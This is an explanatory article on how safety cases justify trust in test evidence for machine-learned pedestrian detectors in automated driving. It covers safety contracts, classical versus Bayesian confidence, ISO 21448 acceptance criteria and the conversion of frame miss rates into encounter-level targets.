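# Confidence arguments for the performance of machine-learned driving functions

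## What a confidence argument is and why learned driving functions need one

A confidence argument gives reasons to believe that a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In automated driving, the evidence is often a test result. For example, a developer runs a pedestrian detector on many recorded encounters with pedestrians, counts the misses and concludes that the detector misses few enough. The confidence argument has to justify drawing that conclusion from the count, for instance by showing that the recordings resemble the roads on which the car will drive and that there are enough of them to support the claimed miss rate.

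In an invented example, a company claims that its pedestrian detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000. An encounter is one meeting between the car and a pedestrian, from when detection first becomes possible until the car has passed.

### Highly automated driving and learned perception

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. "Highly automated driving" here means Levels 3 to 5, at which the system performs the entire "dynamic driving task". *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines this task to include steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the surroundings and responding to them. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it brings the car to a stable stop when it cannot continue.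 Both levels work only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, light, speed and traffic for which engineers designed the system. Level 5 has no such limits.

An automated driving system works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) provide raw measurements. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software predicts how the objects will move and chooses a path and a speed, which a controller carries out. If the perception software leaves a pedestrian off the list, the car may not brake for that person, even if the planning software works perfectly.

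Developers build much of perception from deep neural networks, which are programs with very many numerical parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels people gave to example images. A learned function is a part of the driving system that gets its behaviour from data in this way.

Conventional safety engineering relies on a detailed specification, which learned functions lack. For a brake controller, engineers can write down the correct output for each input and then check the software against that document. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) expresses the ideal as an equation in which the trained model gives the same result as the specification for every possible input. Nobody can write that specification for a pedestrian detector. Pedestrians push prams, carry umbrellas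 and stand half hidden behind vans at dusk, and no one knows a rule over pixel values that picks out all of them and nothing else. Burton and colleagues point out that machine learning is attractive for the same reason, since training infers the function without a detailed specification. The developer has only a finite set of labelled images, which gives the correct output just for those images.

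Engineers can still write partial requirements and test against them. The detector that Burton and colleagues study must recognise pedestrians above a certain size in pixels, even when a given share of the body is hidden, and keep missed and false detections below stated percentages. But these requirements give no procedure for deciding whether a new image contains a pedestrian, so they cannot replace the missing specification.

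Inspecting the network can provide some of the evidence. Burton and colleagues used 383 street images from Munich to look for feature maps (intermediate outputs of the network) that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. They list ten that were active more than 80% of the time when the lower body was visible and at most 25% of the time when they masked it. This can help engineers find weaknesses, because a detector that relies heavily on legs may fail when a parked car hides them. But it doesn't yield a miss rate, so a numerical claim, such as one miss in 10,000, rests mostly on tests.

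A miss rate also depends on the conditions the car drives in. The ODD defines the conditions of intended use, and the operational profile describes how often each situation in the ODD occurs, as a probability distribution. Suppose the invented detector misses one encounter in 20,000 by day and one in 2,000 by night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.95 misses per 10,000 encounters and the claim holds. If 30% do, the rate is 1.85 and the claim fails, even though the detector and the ODD are unchanged.

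### Separating safety from confidence

Safety cases are older than automated driving. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes a shift in European regulation away from prescriptive codes and towards arguments that developers and operators must construct themselves. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval. A safety case is usually structured as a tree. The top is a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these roads". Narrower claims, often one for each hazard, support it, and evidence such as a test report or a design analysis supports the claims at the bottom.

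For a long time, authors put everything into this one tree, including their reasons for trusting the evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues objected in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011) that the result was often a rambling document in which reviewers lost sight of the risks and authors overlooked gaps. They proposed two separate but linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards, while the confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

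In the invented case, the safety argument includes the claim "the detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000", with the test report as its evidence. The confidence argument includes the statements "a second team checked the labels" and "the software in the test was the software in the car". Neither statement makes the car safer, but if either is false, the test report may be worthless. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which software tests can give misleading results, including general forms of both problems: a faulty oracle (the means of deciding whether an output was right, here the labels) and testers who unknowingly test the wrong version.

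The two arguments connect at assurance claim points, which are marked places in the safety case where the author must provide a confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues attach them to three kinds of assertion: that the lower claims are enough to establish the one above, that the stated context (a list of hazards, for instance) is the right one, and that the cited evidence is good enough. Burton and colleagues mark six such points for a learned function. For assertions about evidence, the author has to defend both its trustworthiness and its appropriateness. An error-free report of motorway tests, for example, may be trustworthy but is not appropriate evidence for a claim about city streets.

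The confidence argument must also address gaps in its author's knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues call a gap that prevents complete confidence an assurance deficit, and they want the author to identify such gaps and show that the remaining ones are tolerable. In their example, the safety argument for a hypothetical insulin pump relies on a design document that a word processor might have corrupted. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such a defect in the word processor and because tests of the finished pump would reveal errors in the document anyway.

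The same reasoning gives a less reassuring answer for the pedestrian detector if nobody has checked the labels on its night images. A check might confirm the labels, or it might find pedestrians whom both the labellers and the detector missed, so those misses were never counted. Nothing else in the safety case would obviously reveal this error. Hawkins and colleagues offer four remedies. The developer could change the design by adding a radar, the operation by keeping the car off the road at night, the safety argument by finding an independent source of evidence, or the evidence behind the confidence argument by checking the labels.

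The case for the split is plausible, but in 2011 its only support was a worked example and what Hawkins and colleagues called preliminary experience of clearer and shorter arguments. A better layout also doesn't make an author more honest. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) still lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and treating safety cases as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice, and expects changes to the process to help more than new notations.

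### Two meanings of "95% confidence"

Hawkins and colleagues treat confidence mainly as something to argue for in words, except when the evidence is purely statistical. A count of misses is purely statistical evidence, so the confidence it supports is expressed as a percentage, but that percentage can mean two different things.

A classical statistician can test the claim that a coin lands tails less than one time in ten by tossing it 29 times and passing it only if every toss lands heads. A coin that lands tails exactly one time in ten would pass with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a worse coin would pass less often. So if the coin passes, the statistician reports the claim with 95% confidence. The confidence level is one minus the highest chance that a coin for which the claim is false would pass the test. It measures how well the test screens out bad coins, not the probability that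 this coin is good.

To get that probability, one needs to know something about where the coin came from. Suppose it came out of a bag with two sorts of coin: good ones, which land tails once in a hundred tosses, and bad ones, which land tails once in ten. If half the coins in the bag are good, then after 29 heads the probability that this one is good is about 94%. If only a tenth are good, the calculation is

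(0.1 × 0.99²⁹) / (0.1 × 0.99²⁹ + 0.9 × 0.9²⁹) ≈ 0.64,

and the probability is about 64%. This is posterior confidence, the Bayesian kind: the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, given prior beliefs and the test results. The tosses were identical in both cases, and so was the classical confidence level.

People who decide whether to release a car usually want the Bayesian number, because it answers the question their decision depends on, and they may misread the classical number as a Bayesian one. But the Bayesian number requires a prior that somebody has to defend. The main advantage of the classical number is that it needs no prior, since nobody has a population of pedestrian detectors with known miss rates to base one on. If a report gives "95% confidence" without saying which kind it means, readers can't tell whether the release question is still unanswered or a prior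 still needs to be defended.

A third use of the word "confidence" causes trouble in perception work. A neural network usually outputs a score with each detection, such as "pedestrian, 0.97", and engineers call this a confidence score. High scores cannot replace a confidence argument. Each score concerns one object in one image and comes from the function under test. Even if the scores are well calibrated, so that 97% of detections scored 0.97 really are pedestrians, they provide little information about the misses in the claim, which are the pedestrians the network did not detect.

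### Standards and regulation

Four standards cover different parts of the safety problem, but none states how many pedestrians a detector may miss. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, and requires a development process that controls random hardware faults and systematic errors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It requires developers to search for such situations, reduce the risk and validate the result, and it includes an example of how to calculate a test target. The early version available to Burton and colleagues in 2019 concentrated on driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2; the full 2022 standard extends to Level 5. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI components in road vehicles, and requires safety requirements, controls on training and test data, and an assurance argument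 for the component. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires independent assessment and a safety case for the whole product that addresses a long list of topics.

Regulators are also moving towards the safety case. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The package includes UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises the proposal for the technical regulation as requiring manufacturers to document a comprehensive safety case. In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The rules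 become binding on manufacturers through the countries that apply them.

China has approved a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The version that IGARR's *China* (2026) described in March, before final approval, included assessment of a safety case. The British government published draft safety principles for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation of the law in the second half of 2027. The United States had no federal requirement for a safety case when the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 came before Congress. The bill would require manufacturers to develop one and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's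 *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

On 28 April 2026, without waiting for Congress, California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes them as requiring a structured safety case and, for light vehicles, 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. Some provisions applied at once and others follow in stages. The legal definition of a safety case includes the phrase "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", which is almost identical to the wording of a British defence standard from 2007. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants for a deployment permit to describe the evidence for several kinds of safety, including "artificial intelligence safety".

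The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, and it leaves manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used. The department asks for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case rather than all of the evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". An official who reads such a description learns about the test results from the manufacturer, and has to judge them largely by the reasons the manufacturer gives for trusting them.

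## Writing the performance claim and listing what must be defended

Nobody can justify trusting a test result without knowing what claim it should support. The claim "The detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000" does not specify what counts as a miss, how often each kind of encounter occurs, or which version of the software it covers. In their 2019 paper, Burton and colleagues turn claims of this kind into formulas and list what a developer then has to defend. The formulas have gaps, and filling them shows what a complete claim must contain.

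### The safety contract

A safety contract lists assumptions about a component's surroundings and states what the component guarantees as long as they hold. Burton and colleagues took the idea from *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017). For the invented detector, the assumptions might be that the camera works, the lens is clean and the car is travelling at 50 km/h or less. The guarantee might be that the detector reports each pedestrian's position to within half a metre.

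Let I be the set of all possible inputs and M the trained model. A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions, and G(i, M(i)) means that the model's output for i satisfies the guarantee. The contract is then

for every i in I: if A(i), then G(i, M(i)).

This contract is easier to meet than a perfect match with a specification, because inputs outside the assumptions don't count and a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian does no harm. Testers can also refute it by finding a single input that satisfies A and violates G, and Burton and colleagues suggest using this condition to steer an automated search for failures.

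No real pedestrian detector would survive such a search, so they relax the contract to a probability:

for every i in I with A(i): ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance.

Here ρ is the probability that the model meets its guarantee, and ContractPerformance is the level ρ has to exceed. One miss in 10,000 corresponds to a level of 0.9999.

### The six assurance claim points

Burton and colleagues place this contract in a safety case with six assurance claim points. The questions in the last column are part of the invented example.

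| Point | What the author has to defend | A question about the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assumptions about the ODD and the neighbouring components are valid | What keeps the lens clean in winter? |
| 2 | The guarantees are strong enough for the safety of the whole system | Is one miss in 10,000 rare enough, given what the car does after a miss? |
| 3 | The training process, the type of model and its settings lead to a function that meets its requirements | Can a network of this size pick out a child at 60 metres? |
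| 4 | The training data are sufficient | Did the network see enough wheelchair users? |
| 5 | The test data are sufficient to support the claim | Does the test set contain rainy nights? |
| 6 | The results from those data are sufficient to support the claim | Does the score measure missed encounters or something else? |

Points 1 and 2 depend on the rest of the car, so the perception team can't settle them alone. Points 3 and 4 concern how the function was developed. They can make a low miss rate more believable, but a well-run training process can't establish a specific figure such as one in 10,000. The argument for that figure therefore depends mostly on points 5 and 6.

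### Four claims about the test evidence

Burton and colleagues express the role of a test in one more formula. Leaving aside some of the notation, it is

if E(s) > MeasurementTarget, then ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance,

where s is a sample of inputs and E is a measurement on that sample, such as the share of tests passed. A developer can find out whether the "if" part is true by running the test. The step to the "then" part needs an argument, which Burton and colleagues divide into four claims. Two belong to point 5 and two to point 6.

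Under point 5, the author has to show that the sample can reveal faults that would violate the requirements, and that it represents the inputs the function will meet. These aims can conflict. Suppose one encounter in 50,000 involves a person lying in the road, and the invented detector misses every such person. A perfectly representative sample of 10,000 encounters would have about an 82% chance of containing none. A tester who added a few hundred such encounters would find the fault, but the share of misses in the enlarged sample would no longer estimate the miss rate on the road. Developers therefore often need one set of tests for finding faults and another for estimating the rate.

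The example also shows that the detector could satisfy its contract and still miss every person lying in the road, because this would add only 0.2 misses per 10,000 encounters. Point 2 covers whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the contract may need a second guarantee for that group. In *CUBICS* (2026), a contract has a separate guarantee for each situation, such as a combination of rain, wind and time of day.

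Under point 6, the author has to show that the measurement tracks contract performance. Burton and colleagues' requirements limit the percentage of missed detections per frame (a single camera image), but a pedestrian usually appears in many frames. If a detector misses 500 frames in total across 1,000 encounters of 50 frames each, its frame miss rate is 1%. That rate could mean it lost 500 pedestrians for one frame each, which probably harms nobody, or that it missed ten pedestrians for all 50 frames.

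The remaining claim is that the result extends to untested inputs, even when failures have causes nobody has identified. It is the hardest of the four to support because a developer can't deliberately include a situation in the test set that they haven't thought of.

### What the formulas leave out

The 2019 formulas use a probability without specifying what is random. A trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image, so on each input it either meets the guarantee or doesn't, and the probability for that input is 1 or 0. Requiring a probability above 0.9999 for every input therefore means requiring success on every input, which is the same as the strict contract. The randomness is in which input the car will meet next. The operational profile describes this, but the formulas have no term for it.

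Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, added the missing term. If P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in the ODD, the condition becomes

(sum of P(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC.

The left side is the probability that the detector meets its guarantee on an input drawn from the profile, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, which Burton writes as a minimum success rate (0.9999 in the invented case) rather than a maximum failure rate.

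A developer measures something simpler, the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests. This gives every tested input the same weight, so it estimates the failure rate on the road only if the sample follows the profile. The invented detector that fails ten times as often by night as by day would average about 0.59 misses per 10,000 encounters on a test set where 2% of encounters happen at night, but 1.85 on roads where 30% do. Burton acknowledges this problem and adds that nobody can perfectly characterise the profile of a system as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation.

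The 2019 formula is also too loose about the sample. It requires only that some sample exist for which the "if... then" statement holds, so almost any detector satisfies it if we read it literally. Suppose the sample is one pedestrian whom the detector missed. The pass rate is zero, so the "if" part is false, and in logic that makes the whole statement true. Burton and colleagues surely mean the sample that the developer tested, but the formula doesn't restrict how the developer chose it. A company could try six test sets, report the best one, and still satisfy the formula.

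Finally, the formula has no confidence level, so it treats the step from sample to claim as certain, even though a sample can mislead by chance. Suppose the true miss rate is two in 10,000, twice the allowed rate, and the company tests 10,000 independent encounters drawn from the profile. If it accepts a detector with at most one miss, this one passes about 41% of the time. Burton replaces the ordinary "if... then" with an inductive one and describes the step as a "leap of faith" that the evidence should make as small as possible. A confidence level quantifies only the part of that leap due to random sampling. It doesn't cover wrong labels or a wrong profile.

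### The claim in full

With these gaps closed, the invented company's claim might read:

> Release 4.2 of the detector, running on the production camera and computer, fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters drawn from operational profile P3 (driving in Munich in all seasons, 5 a.m. to midnight), provided the assumptions of its safety contract hold. An encounter starts when the car could first detect a pedestrian and ends when the car has passed them. The detector fails unless it has reported the pedestrian within half a metre of the true position in five consecutive frames by the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision. The company makes this claim with 95% classical confidence, meaning that a detector with a higher failure rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

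Defining the failure event takes the most words. A detector that notices a pedestrian only one metre in front of the bumper has failed, even though it did detect the person. Burton points out that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant and how hidden a pedestrian the detector must still find, and how many consecutive errors the car can tolerate. Burton's own version requires correct detection within any sequence of N images, accurate enough to avoid collisions, with the numbers to be set for each application. In the invented claim, these numbers are the five frames and the half metre, which the company would have to derive from the car's braking and planning.

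Using the encounter as the unit of trial avoids the problem with frames, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses throughout the encounter counts as one failure, however many images there are. The profile needs a name and a version because the company will revise it as it learns more about the roads, and the same test results may support the claim under one version but not the next. The bound of one in 10,000 needs its own derivation from the harm that people are prepared to tolerate.

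"Release 4.2" has to cover more than the network's parameters. Burton and colleagues note that lenses, image filters and buffers process the input before it reaches the network and may differ between the training set-up and the car. Engineers may also remove parts of the network or lower its numerical precision to fit it on the car's computer. Either change creates a different function, which may have a different miss rate.

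The release also has to specify whether the claim covers the network alone or the network together with later checks. Burton's later formulas treat the share of errors that such checks catch as a separate quantity with its own target. If the network fails in five encounters out of 10,000 and a radar check catches 80% of those failures in time, one remains. The claim then holds only for the combination. Burton warns, however, that there may be no effective check of this kind for missed objects.

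The phrase "provided that the assumptions hold" deserves suspicion, because a company can make almost any claim true by assuming enough. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, therefore include the case in which the assumptions fail. Their example is a motorway function that must not miss construction signs. Its contract assumes a working camera and specified weather, and it also requires measures that detect a broken assumption and switch the function off. The underlying arithmetic is the law of total probability:

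P(G) = P(A) × P(G given A) + P(not A) × P(G given not A).

Suppose the invented detector fails in exactly one encounter in 10,000 while its assumptions hold. A dirty lens breaks those assumptions in 1% of encounters, and the detector then misses one pedestrian in 20. Its overall failure rate is about six in 10,000, and about five of those six failures come from the dirty lens. A test on clean images would not reveal those five, so claim point 1 needs its own evidence.

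### A case study on hidden legs

Burton and colleagues' requirement about partly hidden pedestrians led them to run an experiment looking for feature maps that respond to the lower body. The usual evidence would be a pass rate on a test set that includes partly hidden people, but they wanted to know what they might not learn from such a pass rate.

They trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a collection of street images with labelled pedestrians. To find candidate maps, they traced the activity of individual maps back to the pixels that caused it. They then checked the candidates by masking the lower half of every pedestrian the network had detected. They counted a map as active if its average value was higher in the lower half of the pedestrian's box than over the whole map.

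One map was active 84.63% of the time without the mask and 5.0% with it. Another map, from the layer that joins two groups of outputs, is also listed as active 84.63% of the time without the mask, but 25.0% with it. In the standard SqueezeNet design these seem to be the same map, since the joining layer puts 192 other maps in front of it and the two channel numbers, 72 and 264, differ by 192. Burton and colleagues don't explain why the two masked percentages differ. The general drop is clear, but the exact percentages may not be reliable.

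They conclude that the network had learned to respond to particular body parts, and that counting misses among partly hidden pedestrians would not have shown what caused each prediction. This helps with point 5, because a developer who knows that a detector depends on legs can check whether the test set contains enough people whose legs are hidden.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about failures. Burton and colleagues report how masking affected activity inside the network, but not whether the network still detected the pedestrian. Because they measured activity in the area they had masked, the mask might also reduce activity in a map that responds to edges or texture in general. They masked only pedestrians the network had detected, so the experiment excluded the missed pedestrians that a miss rate counts.

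To calculate how much hidden legs contribute to the failure rate, a developer would have to measure how often the detector misses people whose legs are hidden and multiply that by how often such encounters occur in the profile. If legs are hidden in 3% of encounters and the invented detector misses one in 100 of those people, these misses alone come to three per 10,000 encounters, three times the whole allowance.

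### How far existing methods support the claim

Burton and colleagues also judged two common kinds of evidence against the four claims. Test datasets did best on relevance, because a failure on a realistic image directly indicates a weakness in the function. They did worse on the rest, because an overall score can hide a systematic fault, such as relying too heavily on legs, and the test data probably share the biases of the training data. The size and make-up of the dataset limit how strong a performance claim it can support.

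The other kind was robustness analysis against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that alter the network's output. The method Burton and colleagues examined exhaustively searches a bounded region around a given image, so its result is sound for that region, but it covers only the images chosen as starting points. They found no clear link between its measurements and contract performance, and no clear way to extend the result to all inputs. A company could prove that no small change makes the detector stop detecting any of 1,000 pedestrians and still know little about how often it misses other pedestrians.

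They concluded that existing approaches provided "evidence of only limited value for a safety assurance case". This conclusion goes beyond the two methods they assessed, and it rests on reasoning rather than on a comparison between test scores and failures on the road. Still, the reasoning is sound, and later papers repeat the complaint. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) describes the relation between common metrics and safety requirements as often unclear. In another 2024 paper, Herd and Burton call it problematic to judge safety by single figures such as recall, the share of pedestrians that a detector finds. Both papers share an author with the original, so they are not independent confirmation.

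Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write the problem as an approximation:

share of tested inputs with property P ≈ probability that G holds on an input drawn from the profile.

P stands for properties that engineers can measure, such as robustness to sensor noise, when they can't measure the guarantee directly. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between these properties and the guarantee the "assurance gap". More tests reduce the part of the gap that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from a wrong profile or from measuring a property that has little to do with missed pedestrians. A robustness score may therefore have a very narrow statistical margin and still be poor evidence for the claim.

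For a pedestrian detector, one of the most severe uncertainties they identify is an incomplete understanding of what a pedestrian is. They suggest requiring the function to detect all human and non-human obstacles, making more restrictive assumptions about the environment, and continuing to collect observations after release. Requiring it to detect all obstacles would simplify the failure event in the claim, but someone would then have to decide what counts as an obstacle, for example whether a plastic bag does.

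Burton and Herd think that a convincing argument may be possible when the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or when the system is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument "not conceivable based on current methods and technologies". A neural network that looks for pedestrians in city traffic seems to belong to this group. But their paper is theoretical and sets no threshold for "high" uncertainty, and they leave a better measure of complexity to future work.

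They advise starting with restricted conditions and lifting the restrictions as evidence from use accumulates. The invented company could start with one shuttle route, in daylight and at 30 km/h, instead of all of Munich. Each extension would change the profile, so the company would have to defend its claim again.

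## Setting the target that the test evidence must meet

A perception team has to derive its limit on missed detections from the harm that people will tolerate on the road, rather than from studying the detector. In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the highest rate of harm, or of hazardous behaviour, that someone judges tolerable. The validation target is the test result that the developer takes as showing that the system meets the criterion. Deriving the target from the criterion requires several estimates, and an error in any of them shifts the target.

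### Choosing a tolerable rate of harm

ISO 21448 lists four benchmarks for acceptable risk. Under positive risk balance, the system must cause less harm than human drivers do. GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", compares the system with a similar one already in use. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to their benefit. Under minimal endogenous mortality, a new technology may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the healthiest age group. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) say they know of only one alternative, "effectively no fleet incidents", which Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025) presents as a proposal.

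Germany's federal ethics commission supports a positive risk balance, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) quotes its view that approval is justifiable only if automated driving promises less damage than human driving. But human driving does not provide a single target rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the average German driver at 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives the same rate for severe accidents alone, and recommends a target 10 to 100 times better. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that humans drive at least 250 million kilometres for each death they cause. At 50 km/h, that is at most one death in five million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

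The invented company sets a target of 10⁻⁵ pedestrian collisions per hour. This is lenient, since Popov and colleagues use that figure for accidents of every kind. If the company runs 1,000 cars for 3,000 hours a year each, the target allows 30 pedestrian collisions a year, which is too many to count as effectively no incidents.

### From collisions to missed encounters

Most misses harm nobody, so the tolerable rate of misses is higher than the tolerable rate of collisions. An annex to ISO 21448, which offers guidance rather than requirements, connects the two with a chain of conditional probabilities:

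A = R × P(E given HB) × P(C given E) × P(S given C).

A is the acceptance criterion and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour HB. P(E given HB) is the exposure factor, the chance that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it could do harm. P(C given E) is the chance that neither a person nor another part of the car then prevents the accident. P(S given C) is the chance that the accident is as severe as the harm in the criterion.

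In the invented case, the hazardous behaviour is to drive on after missing a pedestrian. The company estimates that 20% of missed pedestrians are in the car's path or step into it, and that a quarter of those encounters end in a collision. The criterion covers every collision, however slight the injury, so the severity factor is 1. The chance that a missed encounter ends in a collision is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.05. The car meets two pedestrians per hour, so the limit per encounter is

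10⁻⁵ / (2 × 0.05) = 10⁻⁴,

or one miss in 10,000.

A more cautious developer would treat every miss as a collision, and the invented detector could then miss only one pedestrian in 200,000. ISO 21448 takes a similar approach in an automatic emergency braking example that Betschinske and colleagues analyse. The example compares the rate of unintended braking directly with the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, even though most unintended braking causes no collision. Using the factor of 0.05 allows 20 times as many misses, so the factor deserves as much scrutiny as the test result.

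### Confidence in the factors

Suppose the company got its estimate of 0.05 by simulating 200 missed encounters, ten of which ended in a collision. The true chance could easily be higher. The upper limit with 97.5% confidence is 0.09, which lowers the target to 0.56 misses per 10,000 encounters.

The company needs 97.5% confidence here because two errors are now possible. The true chance of a collision may lie above the calculated limit, with probability at most a₁, and a detector that misses too many pedestrians may pass its test, with probability at most a₂. The final conclusion can be false only if at least one of these errors occurs, which has probability at most a₁ + a₂, even if the errors are related. The overall confidence is therefore at least 1 − (a₁ + a₂), a rule that Betschinske and colleagues cite from ISO 21448. Two results at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% overall, so to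 reach 95%, the company can allow 2.5% for each error. This assumes the encounter rate is known. If the company estimates it, part of the 5% must also cover the error in that estimate.

The chain in the standard has no confidence levels. Betschinske and colleagues think this may be acceptable because the result serves as a threshold and many established benchmarks also lack confidence limits. They add that including such limits would strengthen the argument. Their defence is reasonable for a national accident statistic based on thousands of events, but much weaker for a factor based on ten simulated collisions.

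### Objections to the chain

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the factors in the chain depend on the system as well as the road, so a developer can't simply look them up in field data. Their example is a car hit by a sheet of ice from the roof of a truck. The chance of having a truck in front depends on the car's route planning, and rises if the system works only in traffic jams or behind another vehicle. Similarly, if a new route planner takes the invented car through side streets with four encounters per hour instead of two, the target halves even though the detector is unchanged. The 0.05 is also hard to take from records of human driving, because people usually slow down for a pedestrian they have seen, while a car that has missed one doesn't.

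Another objection is that P(S given C) should depend on everything earlier in the chain, including the behaviour and its cause, and the same applies to the other factors. Ignoring this dependence can change whether a detector appears to meet the target. With 10% of encounters at night, the invented detector that fails ten times as often by night as by day misses 0.95 in 10,000 and meets the target. If a miss leads to a collision 3% of the time by day and 15% by night, the average over all encounters is 4.2%, below the assumed 5%. But more than half of the misses happen at night, so the car has about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, nearly twice the limit.

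Putze and colleagues also point out that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm. The ice may hit the car because it followed the truck too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. They replace the single product with a sum:

P(harm) ≤ sum of P(T) × P(B given T) × P(E given B, T) × P(H given E, B, T).

The sum covers all known combinations of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H. In the invented case, the car may also hit a pedestrian that the detector reported, if the planner predicts the pedestrian's path wrongly. If such collisions account for 40% of the tolerable rate, the detector may miss only 0.6 encounters in 10,000. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest reserving a tenth to a half of the total risk for perception, but call these fractions ad hoc. In an example from Fraunhofer's *Safetronic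 2024* (2024), the firm exida subtracts 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures before setting a target for the rest.

The corrected formula still assumes that harm arises only through combinations that somebody has identified. A developer who uses it has to reserve part of the tolerable risk for unidentified combinations, and no formula gives the size of that reserve.

### From missed frames to missed encounters

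The target is expressed in encounters, but frame miss rate, recall and average precision don't convert directly into missed encounters. Average precision combines recall with the share of detections that are correct.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) construct an argument that connects a limit on crashes caused by perception errors to the detector's error rates per frame. They divide the limit among hazardous situations, with a reserve for situations nobody has identified. For each situation, they multiply how often it occurs, how often the detector then produces a dangerous series of errors, and how often such a series ends in a crash. They calculate the second of these frequencies from the error rates per frame, separately for conditions that affect perception, such as crowded scenes.

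The case study concerns a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, loses the stopped car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Physical analysis and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames per second, causes a crash. For a crash to occur, the detector must therefore miss the car in at least 14 frames (nine before the tracker loses it and five while braking is interrupted) of an approach that lasts at most 55 frames.

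| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames in which the detector missed the car | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit from a 99% interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The limit in the last row, weighted by how common each kind of scene is, is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous series in 10,000 approaches.

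The detector missed a smaller share of frames in the crowded scenes, but these scenes account for almost 90% of that figure because their sample was small, with three misses in 67 frames. Salay and colleagues calculated the upper limit with a normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few misses. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 15%, and the combined figure rises to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, 16 times as high.

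The last row also depends on misses in successive frames being independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 had a shape that the detector never recognised, the frame miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, but a dangerous series of misses would occur in at least one approach in 1,000. A frame miss rate therefore supports a claim about encounters only if the developer also measures how long misses last.

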